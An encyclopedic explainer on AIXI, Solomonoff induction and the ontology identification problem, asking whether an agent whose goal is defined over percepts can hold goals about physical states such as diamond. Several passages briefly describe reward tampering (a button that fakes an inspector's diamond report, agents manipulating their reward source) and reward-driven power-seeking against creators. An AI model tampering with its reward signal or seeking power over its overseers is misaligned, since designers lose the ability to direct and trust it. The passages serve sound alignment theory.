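# AIXI and the ontology problem: why an agent whose goal is defined over its observations cannot be given a goal about physical states

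## What AIXI is and what an agent's ontology is

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define the best way to act in an unknown world given unlimited computing power. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which means that it receives a numerical reward from time to time and acts to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. AIXI considers every computable explanation of the inputs it has received so far, gives short explanations more weight than long ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI's use is theoretical. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, compare it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, an unrealistic case that anyone must be able to picture before moving on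 to harder ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but cautions that badly chosen starting beliefs can spoil its performance.

The ontology problem concerns what goals such an agent can have. AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, but people who build agents mostly want something to happen outside the agent. They may want a room to stay warm or, in the literature's standard test case, as much of the universe as possible to become diamond. AIXI is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs, and it is far from obvious how anyone could write warmth or diamond into that definition. If someone did so using current physics, the agent might later learn a better physics in which the old terms no longer refer to anything.

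### Actions, percepts and histories

In each cycle *t*, the agent takes an action *a*<sub>t</sub> and then receives from its environment a percept *e*<sub>t</sub>, which consists of an observation *o*<sub>t</sub> and a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors of its limbs. Its observations are camera images and sound, and its reward combines the state of its battery and body parts with marks from a teacher. Rewards can be scarce. In chess, for example, the agent might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

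The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, *a*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> and so on. A policy is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) models the agent and its surroundings as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries the agent's actions to its surroundings, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read. Hutter calls the contents of these work tapes "secrets". This division between agent and surroundings was later called the Cartesian boundary. The two machines have symmetric roles until Hutter adds a reward. He adds it because humans will be the surroundings with which the agent communicates, and they want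 to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses "environment" as a technical term for a sequence of functions that give the probability of percepts, conditional on the agent's actions. It applies this definition to both the agent's true surroundings and the agent's own guess about them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds the requirement that an environment be chronological, which means that no percept depends on an action the agent has yet to take. An environment is like a table with a row for every history together with the latest action, a column for every possible percept, and a probability in each cell, but no columns for physical things such as atoms or rooms.

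The agent could never fill in such a table by counting cases. Hutter imagined an agent that exchanges about 2<sup>16</sup> bits per cycle and lives for about 2<sup>32</sup> cycles. He treats the complete history as the agent's state, so no row ever comes up twice. To learn, the agent therefore needs a principle for generalizing from the rows it has visited to those it hasn't.

### The universal prior

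Ray Solomonoff supplied that principle in 1964, for the simpler case of an observer who predicts a sequence of symbols without acting. He treated every computer program as a possible explanation of the sequence. A program of length ℓ bits receives the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is the chance that someone who tossed a fair coin for each bit would happen to write that program. The weight of a string of symbols *x* is then the sum over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

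$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and the star means that anything may follow *x*. This assignment of weights is called the universal prior. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares (2015) explains the penalty intuitively. There are 2<sup>N</sup> explanations of N bits, so as N grows, any particular one must get less weight. When several programs produce the same output, their weights add up, and the shortest program contributes the largest share. The length of that shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, and for most purposes a hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2<sup>−K</sup>. Choosing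 a different universal machine changes all these lengths by at most a constant.

The predictor learns by discarding each program whose output contradicts the data, while the remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, the predictor's squared errors, added up over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × *K*(μ), plus a constant. For a world whose rules take 1,000 bits to write down, that is roughly 350. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink to zero.

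The theorem is about predicting the next symbol, so two programs that print the same symbols satisfy it equally well, even if their internal workings are entirely different. This doesn't matter when prediction is the only goal.

### The equation in two forms

AIXI joins this method of prediction to a method of choice. In the form that Hutter gives in his 2012 overview, the action in cycle *k* of a life that lasts *m* cycles is

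$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_k+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over the programs *q* that print exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub> when the universal machine runs them with the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub> as input. The percepts before cycle *k* are the ones the agent received, so this condition excludes any program that gets the past wrong. Each remaining program adds its weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, and the total measures how plausible this particular future is.

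The expression to the left of the programs adds up the rewards in that same future, *r*<sub>k</sub> to *r*<sub>m</sub>. The maxima and sums then evaluate the tree of possible futures. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each maximum picks the best action given what it would have perceived by then. They alternate in this order because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing its earlier percepts. The "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation.

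The same reward *r* appears twice in the formula, once as a term in the sum and once as a symbol that *q* outputs next to the observation. AIXI therefore values a future only by the rewards in its predicted percepts.

The second form groups the programs by what they predict. Write ν for an environment in the table sense, and *e*<sub>1:m</sub> for the percepts from the first cycle to the last. Then

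$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(r_k+\cdots+r_m\right)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m})$$

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m})$$

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions they come after. The mixture ξ is an average over all environments, each weighted by the universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use such a mixture in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that some programs stop printing, so the probabilities in a row of the table may add up to less than one, and that many authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

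The two forms prescribe the same actions. The sum over programs in the first form already covers the noisy environments in the second, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The difference that matters for goals is that the first form sums over programs and the second over environments. One program might simulate a room full of atoms, with a camera in the corner, and print what the camera would record. Another might contain no room, only a rule for continuing a stream of camera images. If the two print the same percepts in response to every sequence of actions, they are the same environment, and the second form does not distinguish between them. The first form includes each program separately, but whatever *q* writes on its work tape while producing its output has no effect on what AIXI does.

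### A case with two programs

Suppose only two programs are left, one 2 bits long and the other 4 bits long, and the agent can take action A or B in every cycle.

| Program | Weight | Relative weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

With one cycle left, the agent values A at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so it takes A. The raw weights give 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B, which leads to the same choice, so the weights in the equation don't have to add up to one.

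Suppose the agent has a second cycle, and that A brought a reward of 0 in the first. The shorter program had predicted 1, so it is eliminated, and the relative weight of the longer program rises from 0.2 to 1. A is now worth 0 and B is worth 1, so a single percept has reversed the agent's choice.

Maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. Suppose the agent lives for two cycles, with the same numbers as before. The two programs disagree about the reward for each action, so either first action reveals which program is right. In the second cycle the agent can then be sure of a reward of 1, by taking A under the short program or B under the long one. Starting with A therefore has an expected total reward of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, compared with 1.6 if the agent had to commit to A twice in advance.

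The calculation used only the lengths of the two programs and the rewards they print. It would give the same result whatever the programs described, even if one described a mine and the other a casino.

AIXI's actual calculation covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever print the required output, so AIXI is incomputable. Hutter calls it limit-computable, meaning that a machine can approximate its choices better and better, but with no signal when it has reached them. His bounded version, AIXItl, considers only policies of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle and come with a proof, also of limited length, that they never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these policies and follows the one with the highest estimate. The computation time per cycle is on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × *t*, which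 for 100-bit policies is about 10<sup>30</sup> × *t*.

### Ontologies and what happens when they change

In this literature, an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology, for example, includes squares and pieces. The most direct way to give an agent a goal about the world is to assign a value, or utility, to each state in its ontology. A programmer who designed the ontology will understand it well enough to do this by hand, but she may well not understand one that the agent learned from experience.

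A capable agent will eventually change its ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), starts from this point. Its example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can find the atoms in the region, average their kinetic energy, convert the result to degrees, and score the state by its distance from the target.

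Then the agent adopts quantum physics, because it predicts better. Atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined in quantum physics, and as de Blanc points out, the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The recipe then fails at its first step, because the utility function takes a list of atoms as input and the model no longer supplies one. The region is still as warm as it was, and a thermometer in it would give the same reading. Human physicists kept their concept of temperature through the same change because they knew what they had been using it for, but the agent has only the recipe.

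An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the ontology in which its goal is stated. It can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because it has no way to compare the outcomes of its actions. It needs a rebinding, which is a restatement of the goal in the new ontology that still refers to what its designers meant. For the temperature goal, that would be some quantity in the quantum model that deserves to count as the warmth of the region. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* gives a simpler example. An agent has a goal about carbon atoms, which its model treats as basic objects, and then it learns about nuclei. The common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus of six protons all along and carry on. The article adds that nobody has a formula for doing this.

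Ontology identification is the wider problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model whose form nobody knew in advance. It can arise from the start, without an ontological crisis, if the agent learned the model itself. For the world-models that AIXI uses, Soares poses the problem as finding the atoms in a Turing machine, given the machine and a record of actions and observations. He thinks it plausible that a detailed model of a world containing diamond has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases, and the goal doesn't specify how to find it.

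Hutter describes AIXI's own ontology this way: "Any ontology is implicit in these programs." Each program may divide the world into different kinds of things, or not divide it at all. As the history grows, a program that simulates quantum fields can gain more weight than one that simulates billiard-ball atoms, but AIXI's goal stays the same because the reward is still the same part of the percept. De Blanc names AIXI as the example of an agent that avoids ontological crises in this way, since the set of possible percept sequences is the one part of an ontology that stays fixed. He dislikes this solution, arguing that designers care about changes in the agent's surroundings and that a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

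A goal is a percept goal if its fulfilment depends only on what the agent receives, and a state goal if its fulfilment depends on the state of the world, whether or not the agent ever observes it. Both sides agree that AIXI as defined has a percept goal; Wyeth and Hutter themselves write that it models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. The dispute is over whether anyone can give such an agent a state goal, so that it acts for the sake of the world behind its percepts, and whether the agent would keep that goal as it learns more.

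## The case that AIXI cannot hold goals about physical states

Critics of AIXI accept that it would predict and plan extremely well, but they argue that nobody could direct this ability at a physical outcome, because AIXI ranks futures only by the percepts they contain. Their case has two parts that depend on each other. The first is that the inner workings of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses have no agreed meaning. The second is a short proof about worlds that differ physically but give the agent the same percepts whatever it does.

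### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is an agent that should turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, explains the choice in its article *Ontology identification problem*. Most things people want are hard to define, so if an agent pursuing one of them went wrong, the designers might simply have described the goal badly. Diamond seems to have an exact definition. Its amount is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Soares also sums this count over time, so a diamond that lasts two years scores twice as much as one that lasts one year.

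The test case removes several other difficulties. The agent has unlimited computing power, so it never needs to use a crude model. It runs on a processor that is separate from the rest of the world, and it never meets another agent like itself. If it still fails to make diamond, the likely cause is the link between its goal and the world.

That link involves two unknowns, one of which is what diamond is made of. Designers can define a carbon atom as an atom with six protons, and a proton as a combination of quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. It seems there ought to be a way to pick out carbon atoms for a machine without mentioning quarks, and finding it is part of the problem.

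The other unknown is how the agent's model represents diamond. Even designers who understood carbon perfectly would have to find it in a model that the agent built for itself. According to Arbital, this difficulty would probably arise long before any revolution in physics. A practical agent would describe the world at several levels of detail, perhaps thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It would revise these descriptions, including its description of diamond, whenever it found more efficient ones.

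### Hypotheses as black boxes

AIXI is an extreme case of the representation problem, because its models can be any programs that reproduce the percepts so far. The designers know what such a program's output means, because they chose its format. If the agent has a webcam, the program's next output bits are a prediction of the next bits from the webcam. The designers can therefore write a goal in terms of the output, such as a preference for red pixels. But the output doesn't include the number of diamonds in the world. If the program represents that number at all, it does so on its work tape, in a format that nobody chose.

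Two programs that predict the webcam equally well may have nothing in common on their work tapes. A one-carat diamond contains about 10<sup>22</sup> carbon atoms. One program might list the position of every atom. Another might store the diamond's shape, material and place on a shelf as a handful of numbers, and compute its appearance when the webcam points at it. A procedure that counts the atoms in the first program's list would give the right answer for that program, but zero or nonsense for the other.

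AIXI's predictions combine infinitely many programs, so deciphering a single one, which an engineer might manage, wouldn't be enough. The program with the most weight today may be eliminated tomorrow and replaced by one that nobody has examined. The designers therefore have to write the rule for counting diamonds in advance, and it has to work on whatever programs turn out to matter. Arbital concludes that no general rule leads from an arbitrary successful program to a statement about diamonds, and that AIXI can therefore maximise only direct functions of its sensory input. Making pictures of diamonds the goal doesn't solve the problem, since the agent could put pictures in front of its webcam.

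The article's most extreme example is a program that simulates a large universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves. The program somehow motivates this civilisation to predict the agent's future percepts from its past ones, then prints the civilisation's answers. To measure the diamond in the agent's own world, a counting rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and look for a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, the rule would work only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond the outer universe contains. A rule that only searched for carbon atoms might find many, but it would be counting the civilisation's diamonds, which exist only in the simulation.

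A counting rule that fails on bizarre programs could still be useful if those programs carry little weight. For example, suppose someone adds instructions to a program that encrypt its work tape and decrypt it just before printing. The output stays the same, but a rule that worked on the original program can no longer find anything. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, however, the scrambled version has only 2<sup>−100</sup> times the weight of the original, so AIXI can practically ignore it. A rule that worked on the heaviest programs would satisfy the designers, but nobody has one, because nobody knows what the heaviest programs for the real world look like inside. The black-box argument is therefore best understood as a claim that nobody knows how to write an adequate rule, rather than a proof that none exists.

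Ordinary software, such as a route planner, can make good predictions about real roads from limited inputs, even though its users couldn't follow its calculations. Its programmers can tell what those predictions are about because they designed the map format and know which numbers stand for streets. AIXI's designers didn't write the programs that AIXI considers, and they have no such format to consult.

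### Worlds that no percept can tell apart

Designers could leave the work tapes alone and work only with the history. *A utility maximizing varient [sic] of AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a history utility, a single value for the entire sequence of actions and observations. A history utility is more flexible than a reward. It can depend, for example, on the order of events, or on what the agent did as well as what it saw. A short proof shows that it still has a strict limit.

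Take two worlds, 1 and 2, with any physical contents, and let ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub> be the environments that give their percept probabilities. The agent lives for *m* cycles. Suppose that the two worlds give the same percept probabilities under every sequence of actions:

$$\nu_1(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m}) = \nu_2(e_{1:m}\parallel a_{1:m}) \quad\text{for all } a_{1:m},\, e_{1:m}$$

Now choose any policy π. If π involves no chance, the probability of a complete history *h* in world 1 is ν<sub>1</sub>(*e*<sub>1:m</sub> ∥ *a*<sub>1:m</sub>) when the actions in *h* are the ones that π would pick, and zero otherwise. The same holds for world 2 with ν<sub>2</sub>, so every history is equally probable in both worlds. If π does involve chance, the probabilities of its actions multiply both sides by the same amount, and the conclusion stands. Let *f* be any function that assigns a number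 to each history. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_1^{\pi}[f]=\sum_h P_1^{\pi}(h)\,f(h)=\sum_h P_2^{\pi}(h)\,f(h)=\mathbb{E}_2^{\pi}[f]$$

The proof assumes nothing about *f*, so it applies to every utility function over histories, including the sum of rewards. More experience doesn't help the agent tell the two worlds apart, because each new percept is equally probable in both and leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged.

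For example, an agent lives for 100 cycles and receives the percept 0 in every one, whatever happens. In each cycle it can press a button or wait. A sealed vault that no sensor can reach holds 100 diamonds at the start. Each press adds a diamond to the vault in one possible world (the "making world") and destroys one in another (the "destroying world").

| Policy | Diamonds at the end, making world | Diamonds at the end, destroying world | Percepts in both worlds |
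|---|---|---|---|
| Press in every cycle | 200 | 0 | 0 a hundred times |
| Wait in every cycle | 100 | 100 | 0 a hundred times |

The reward is part of the percept, which never varies, so AIXI has no reason to prefer either policy. A history utility that gives a point for each press leads to the best result in the world where pressing makes diamonds and the worst in the world where pressing destroys them. One that subtracts a point for each press leads to 100 diamonds in both worlds.

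An agent with a goal about the diamonds themselves would have a reason to choose between pressing and waiting. Suppose it gives the making world a relative weight of 0.8 and the destroying world 0.2. If it presses throughout, it expects 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160 diamonds, compared with 100 if it waits, so it presses. With the weights reversed, it would expect only 40 diamonds from pressing, so it would wait.

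A history utility can imitate this agent, which limits what the proof establishes. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected number of diamonds after *k* presses is 100 + 0.6*k*, and the number of presses is part of the history. A designer who used this formula as the history utility would get the behaviour she wanted. But to calculate the 0.6, she would have to know that the programs with the greater weight describe a world in which pressing makes diamonds. She could learn this only from their work tapes, because their outputs are identical. The critics therefore need both the proof that the two worlds can't be told apart from the history and the black-box argument that designers can't supply the missing information from elsewhere.

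The sealed vault is artificial, and most diamonds are easier to inspect. If some sequence of actions would reveal which world the agent is in, the proof doesn't apply, and a history utility can depend on the result, for instance by counting a diamond only after the agent has opened the vault and looked. But the diamond maximiser's goal covers the whole universe, including places from which no signal will ever reach the agent and times after its last cycle. A probe it launches near the end of its life might make diamonds for a million years or break down the next day, and the agent's percepts would be the same either way. Defenders of percept goals can reply that an agent has no use for differences it could never detect.

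### From rewards to world-models

The published criticism first focused on rewards. In *Learning what to value* (2011), Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can produce only agents whose goal is to maximise reward. People want other things, so a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would often work against them. Dewey proposed a "value learner" instead, which starts out uncertain about its utility function and treats its experience as evidence about that function.

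*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey in a footnote that sets reinforcement learners aside. The paper is about future AI systems whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". Dewey's construction does not fully meet that description, because his utility functions take the agent's history of actions and observations as input. The proof about indistinguishable worlds therefore applies to them too. A value learner in the button example could become certain that diamonds are good and still have no way to express a preference for the world in which diamonds are made.

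In 2012 critics turned their attention from the reward to the programs that predict it, whose ontologies a designer can't know. A smaller version of the challenge, from the same discussions, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels across the grid. The task is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that would act to produce gliders, while its hypotheses remain free to describe the grid in any way. This version removes the problem of unknown physics, because the designers know every rule of the agent's world. The designers would still have to find gliders in the agent's model, and in 2012 nobody knew how to do that.

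MIRI's researchers then approached the problem through the question of how to score an agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007, based on the same ideas as AIXI. It runs an agent π in every computable environment *M* whose total reward stays between 0 and 1, and adds up the rewards *R*<sub>M</sub>(π) with more weight on simpler environments:

$$\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,R_M(\pi)$$

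Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that a high score shows only that an agent is good at obtaining favourable observations. A measure of how well the agent would achieve a goal in reality has to depend on what happened in the environment. In the button example, every policy gets a reward of 0, so an agent that fills the vault scores the same as one that empties it.

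A better measure is hard to build from the same materials. People state their goals in terms of things like money, efficient flight paths or flourishing humans, and a judge would have to find these in a Turing machine, as Soares points out. Anyone who wants to define success therefore faces this problem, even if nobody is trying to build the agent. Soares and Fallenstein also ask which types of world-model make ontology identification possible, which leaves open the possibility that arbitrary programs are the wrong type.

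The Arbital article discusses how to make a version of AIXItl that maximises diamonds instead of reward. According to the article, AIXItl has only finitely many hypotheses, but they are no easier to interpret than AIXI's. AIXI's incomputability therefore does not cause the problem.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of AIXI often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AIXI has no goal about physical states, that nobody can give it one by choosing its rewards, and that no agent could reconnect such a goal to physical states after a change of physics.

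That AIXI has no state goal follows from its definition, and nobody disputes it.

Designers cannot give AIXI a goal about physical states by choosing its rewards, although choosing rewards looks like a way of choosing goals. Suppose the designers in the button example hire an inspector, who checks the vault after each cycle and sends AIXI a reward of 1 for every new diamond. AIXI can now distinguish the two worlds. If it is in the making world, it will soon learn to press the button, and it will look like a diamond maximiser. Now suppose it also has a second button, which makes the inspector report a new diamond when there is none. Both buttons bring a reward of 1, so AIXI is indifferent between them. Adding the inspector changed the percepts that the world produces, but AIXI's goal is still to maximise the rewards among them. According to Soares, an agent that maximises reward achieves its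 designers' goal only if doing so is the easiest way to get the reward.

*The Problem with AIXI* makes a similar point about survival. In its dialogue, Xia suggests training an AIXI robot with increasingly severe punishments so that it expects an enormous one if it falls off a cliff. Rob replies that this amounts to making the agent model reality badly so that it won't jump. The training might well keep the robot away from cliffs, but only through a false prediction about percepts, since a wrecked robot receives no punishment or anything else. The agent would still attach no value to the robot's survival.

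The claim about rebinding concerns agents that have state goals, such as de Blanc's temperature controller, so AIXI's equation can neither confirm nor refute it. It also has weaker support than the other two claims. Arbital calls rebinding an open problem, which doesn't show that it has no solution. The claim could also be false even if the other two are true. If physicists found the final theory, no later discovery about what diamond is made of could undermine a goal stated in terms of that theory, but AIXI would still maximize only its reward.

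AIXI never undergoes an ontological crisis because its goal is defined over its observations. Critics do not count this stability as an achievement, since the agent had no goal about atoms to lose. To give it one, designers would have to change the equation so that it evaluates the programs AIXI uses to model its environment as well as their output, or restrict those programs to a format the designers can already interpret. The resulting agent could have a goal about diamonds, but a discovery about carbon could then leave it unable to apply that goal.

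## The case for defining goals over percepts

Defenders of AIXI's restriction to percepts point out that percepts stay the same while an agent revises everything else it believes, and that the agent has nothing else to go on when it acts. Some add that designers can express any goal by choosing the right rewards. Others say the diamond maximiser example makes the problem look stranger than it is.

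### Percepts outlast theories

Suppose de Blanc's temperature controller has a goal about its percepts instead of about atoms. A thermometer sends it a number in each cycle, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever the number is between 19 and 21. When the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its explanation of why the heater raises the number changes. But it still receives the number through the same input, and the same reward rule applies, so it doesn't have to translate its goal into the new physics. AIXI's goal is stable for the same reason.

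De Blanc grants all this but objects that a reward is only a proxy, and that it comes from an external system "that the agent may seek to manipulate".

His objection concerns how well the reward tracks the temperature, and that doesn't change when the agent revises its physics. A thermometer that was accurate before the agent learned quantum mechanics is still accurate afterwards, but a goal about atoms that was exactly right can become meaningless. Designers who expect their agent to revise its physics several times might reasonably prefer a fairly good proxy that keeps working.

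However, changing the agent's hardware can change what a percept goal leads it to do. De Blanc's method for translating goals assumes that the agent's input and output symbols never change, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces its sensors or motors. If a technician swaps the thermometer for one that reads in Fahrenheit, the agent soon learns to predict the new readings. But it still gets its reward for a number near 20, so it cools the room to about −7 °C. A goal about the temperature itself would still have worked after the swap, provided the agent could figure out what the new readings meant.

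### Whether rewards can express any goal

Many researchers in reinforcement learning think that designers lose nothing by working with rewards. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter similarly think that AIXI's objective could encode "essentially arbitrary tasks". But in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas.

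Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to establish exactly which goals it covers. They define a goal as a ranking of histories or, since an agent can rarely be sure which history will follow, a ranking of lotteries over histories. They begin with four conditions from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the ranking compares any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
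- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. For example, maximising one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity. But if a ranking satisfies all four, there is a function *u* that gives each history a utility so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility.

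It is then easy to turn utilities into rewards. Let *h* be the history so far and *t* the next step, which consists of an observation and an action. The reward for the step is the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t;h) = u(ht) - u(h)$$

Over a lifetime, these rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. Maximising the sum of rewards is therefore the same as maximising *u*. However, each reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an observer with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

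Reinforcement learning therefore usually works with Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown that some tasks have no such reward. Imagine, for instance, a robot that visits two rooms in turn and should leave exactly one of their two lamps on. From the second room it can't see the first lamp. Rewards that depend on the history can express this goal:

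| First lamp | Second lamp | Reward in first room | Reward in second room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching on the second lamp earns 1 if the first lamp is off and −1 if the first lamp is on. A Markov reward would have to be the same in both cases, so it would favour the same position of the second switch whatever the robot did in the first room.

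Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition that excludes goals like this one. For every step *t* there must be a discount γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, such that placing *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(*t*). A step can shrink the difference or remove it, but never reverse it. The lamp goal violates this condition, because the robot's choice in the first room reverses which choice is better in the second. Their main theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five conditions if and only if its utilities have the form

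$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where the empty history has a utility of 0. In other words, these are exactly the goals that a discounted sum of Markov rewards can express.

Wyeth and Hutter caution that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not hold in AIXI's setting. In this theorem only the reward has to be Markov, because Bowling and colleagues let the environment depend on the whole history, as AIXI does. AIXI does not need Markov rewards either, because its programs can print any reward after any history. The simpler result, which has four conditions and lets rewards depend on the history, is therefore closer to AIXI's setting.

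Even that result doesn't fit AIXI exactly, because Bowling and colleagues compare lotteries whose probabilities add up to one, and AIXI's probabilities don't always do so. Calculating an expected utility therefore requires deciding whether to treat the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter work out the consequences of both.

The theorem also treats *r* as a fixed function, so the agent always gets the reward that the ranking calls for, whereas the reward in AIXI's equation is whatever symbol arrives. AIXI's hypotheses include programs in which the equipment that sends the reward breaks down or someone else takes control of it. So even if the right reward function exists, AIXI may not expect its rewards to follow it.

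For the dispute about diamonds, though, the most important assumption is the definition of a goal. If a goal is a ranking of histories, a preference between two worlds with identical histories doesn't count as a goal, so the definition excludes the diamonds in the sealed vault before the proof begins. Bowling and colleagues also cover the case of a designer who has a goal and sends rewards to a separate agent, but they define that goal over the designer's observations. This helps if the designer can see more than the agent, like the inspector with access to the vault. The theorem still doesn't cover a diamond that neither of them observes, so it supports Sutton's hypothesis only for goals defined over percepts.

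AIXI's defenders don't insist on rewards. Wyeth and Hutter say that maximising reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose, and they want agents whose final goals a user can specify. The LessWrong post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* defends AIXI against many objections, but in the comments its author calls the reward-seeking version "a product of its time" and expects a wide class of utility functions over histories to work as well.

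### What an agent has to go on

The critics' main complaint is that a history is not the world, and replacing rewards with a function of the history doesn't answer it. When Soares announced his 2015 report online, a reader replied that an agent has to decide from the information in its observations. People may judge it by facts it couldn't have known, but any values it acts on must at least be approximated from what it does know. The reader concluded that designers may as well define its values to be that approximation.

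The reader then proposed a change to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. A value system *V* takes the history up to cycle *t*, written *h*<sub>t</sub>, and returns a reward for that cycle. An agent π is scored in each environment *M* by the sum of these rewards, and simpler environments again get more weight:

$$\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,R_{M,V}(\pi), \qquad R_{M,V}(\pi) = \sum_t V(h_t)$$

The environment no longer supplies the reward, so the designers can choose a *V* that expresses what they care about. The reader admitted this only moves the ontological difficulties into the choice of *V*, but thought they belonged there and not in the definition of intelligence.

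Soares agreed that an agent can use only its observations and its prior, but replied that this doesn't determine what the agent is trying to achieve. One agent might optimise what it sees and another what actually happened, and both would have to work from observations. A doctor, for example, knows her patient's health only through symptoms and tests, but she is trying to improve the patient's health, not the test results.

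He also asked how anyone would find the right *V*. To score an agent for real diamond, *V* would have to take the observations and combine them with a prior and with knowledge of how the agent behaves, in order to estimate the state of the outside world. It would then have to find the diamond in that estimate and measure it. "But that's not a value function," Soares wrote, "that's most of an AGI!" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

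AIXI's ability to predict would not make this easier. One of its programs may contain an accurate model of a diamond mine, but *V* takes only the history as input and has no access to that program. The designers would have to build a second world-model inside *V* and would still face the original problem of identifying the diamonds in it.

The reader is still right that a suitable function exists, as it did in the vault example, and Soares doesn't deny this. He told the reader that anyone can treat ontology identification as part of choosing the value function, but they will still have to do it.

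*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* comes close to agreeing. It describes the primary difficulty in building an AGI that shares human values as "importing our values into its ontology". In the comments, its author says that choosing a utility function aligned with human values is roughly equivalent to the whole alignment problem, which AIXI doesn't solve but does "modularize" to some extent.

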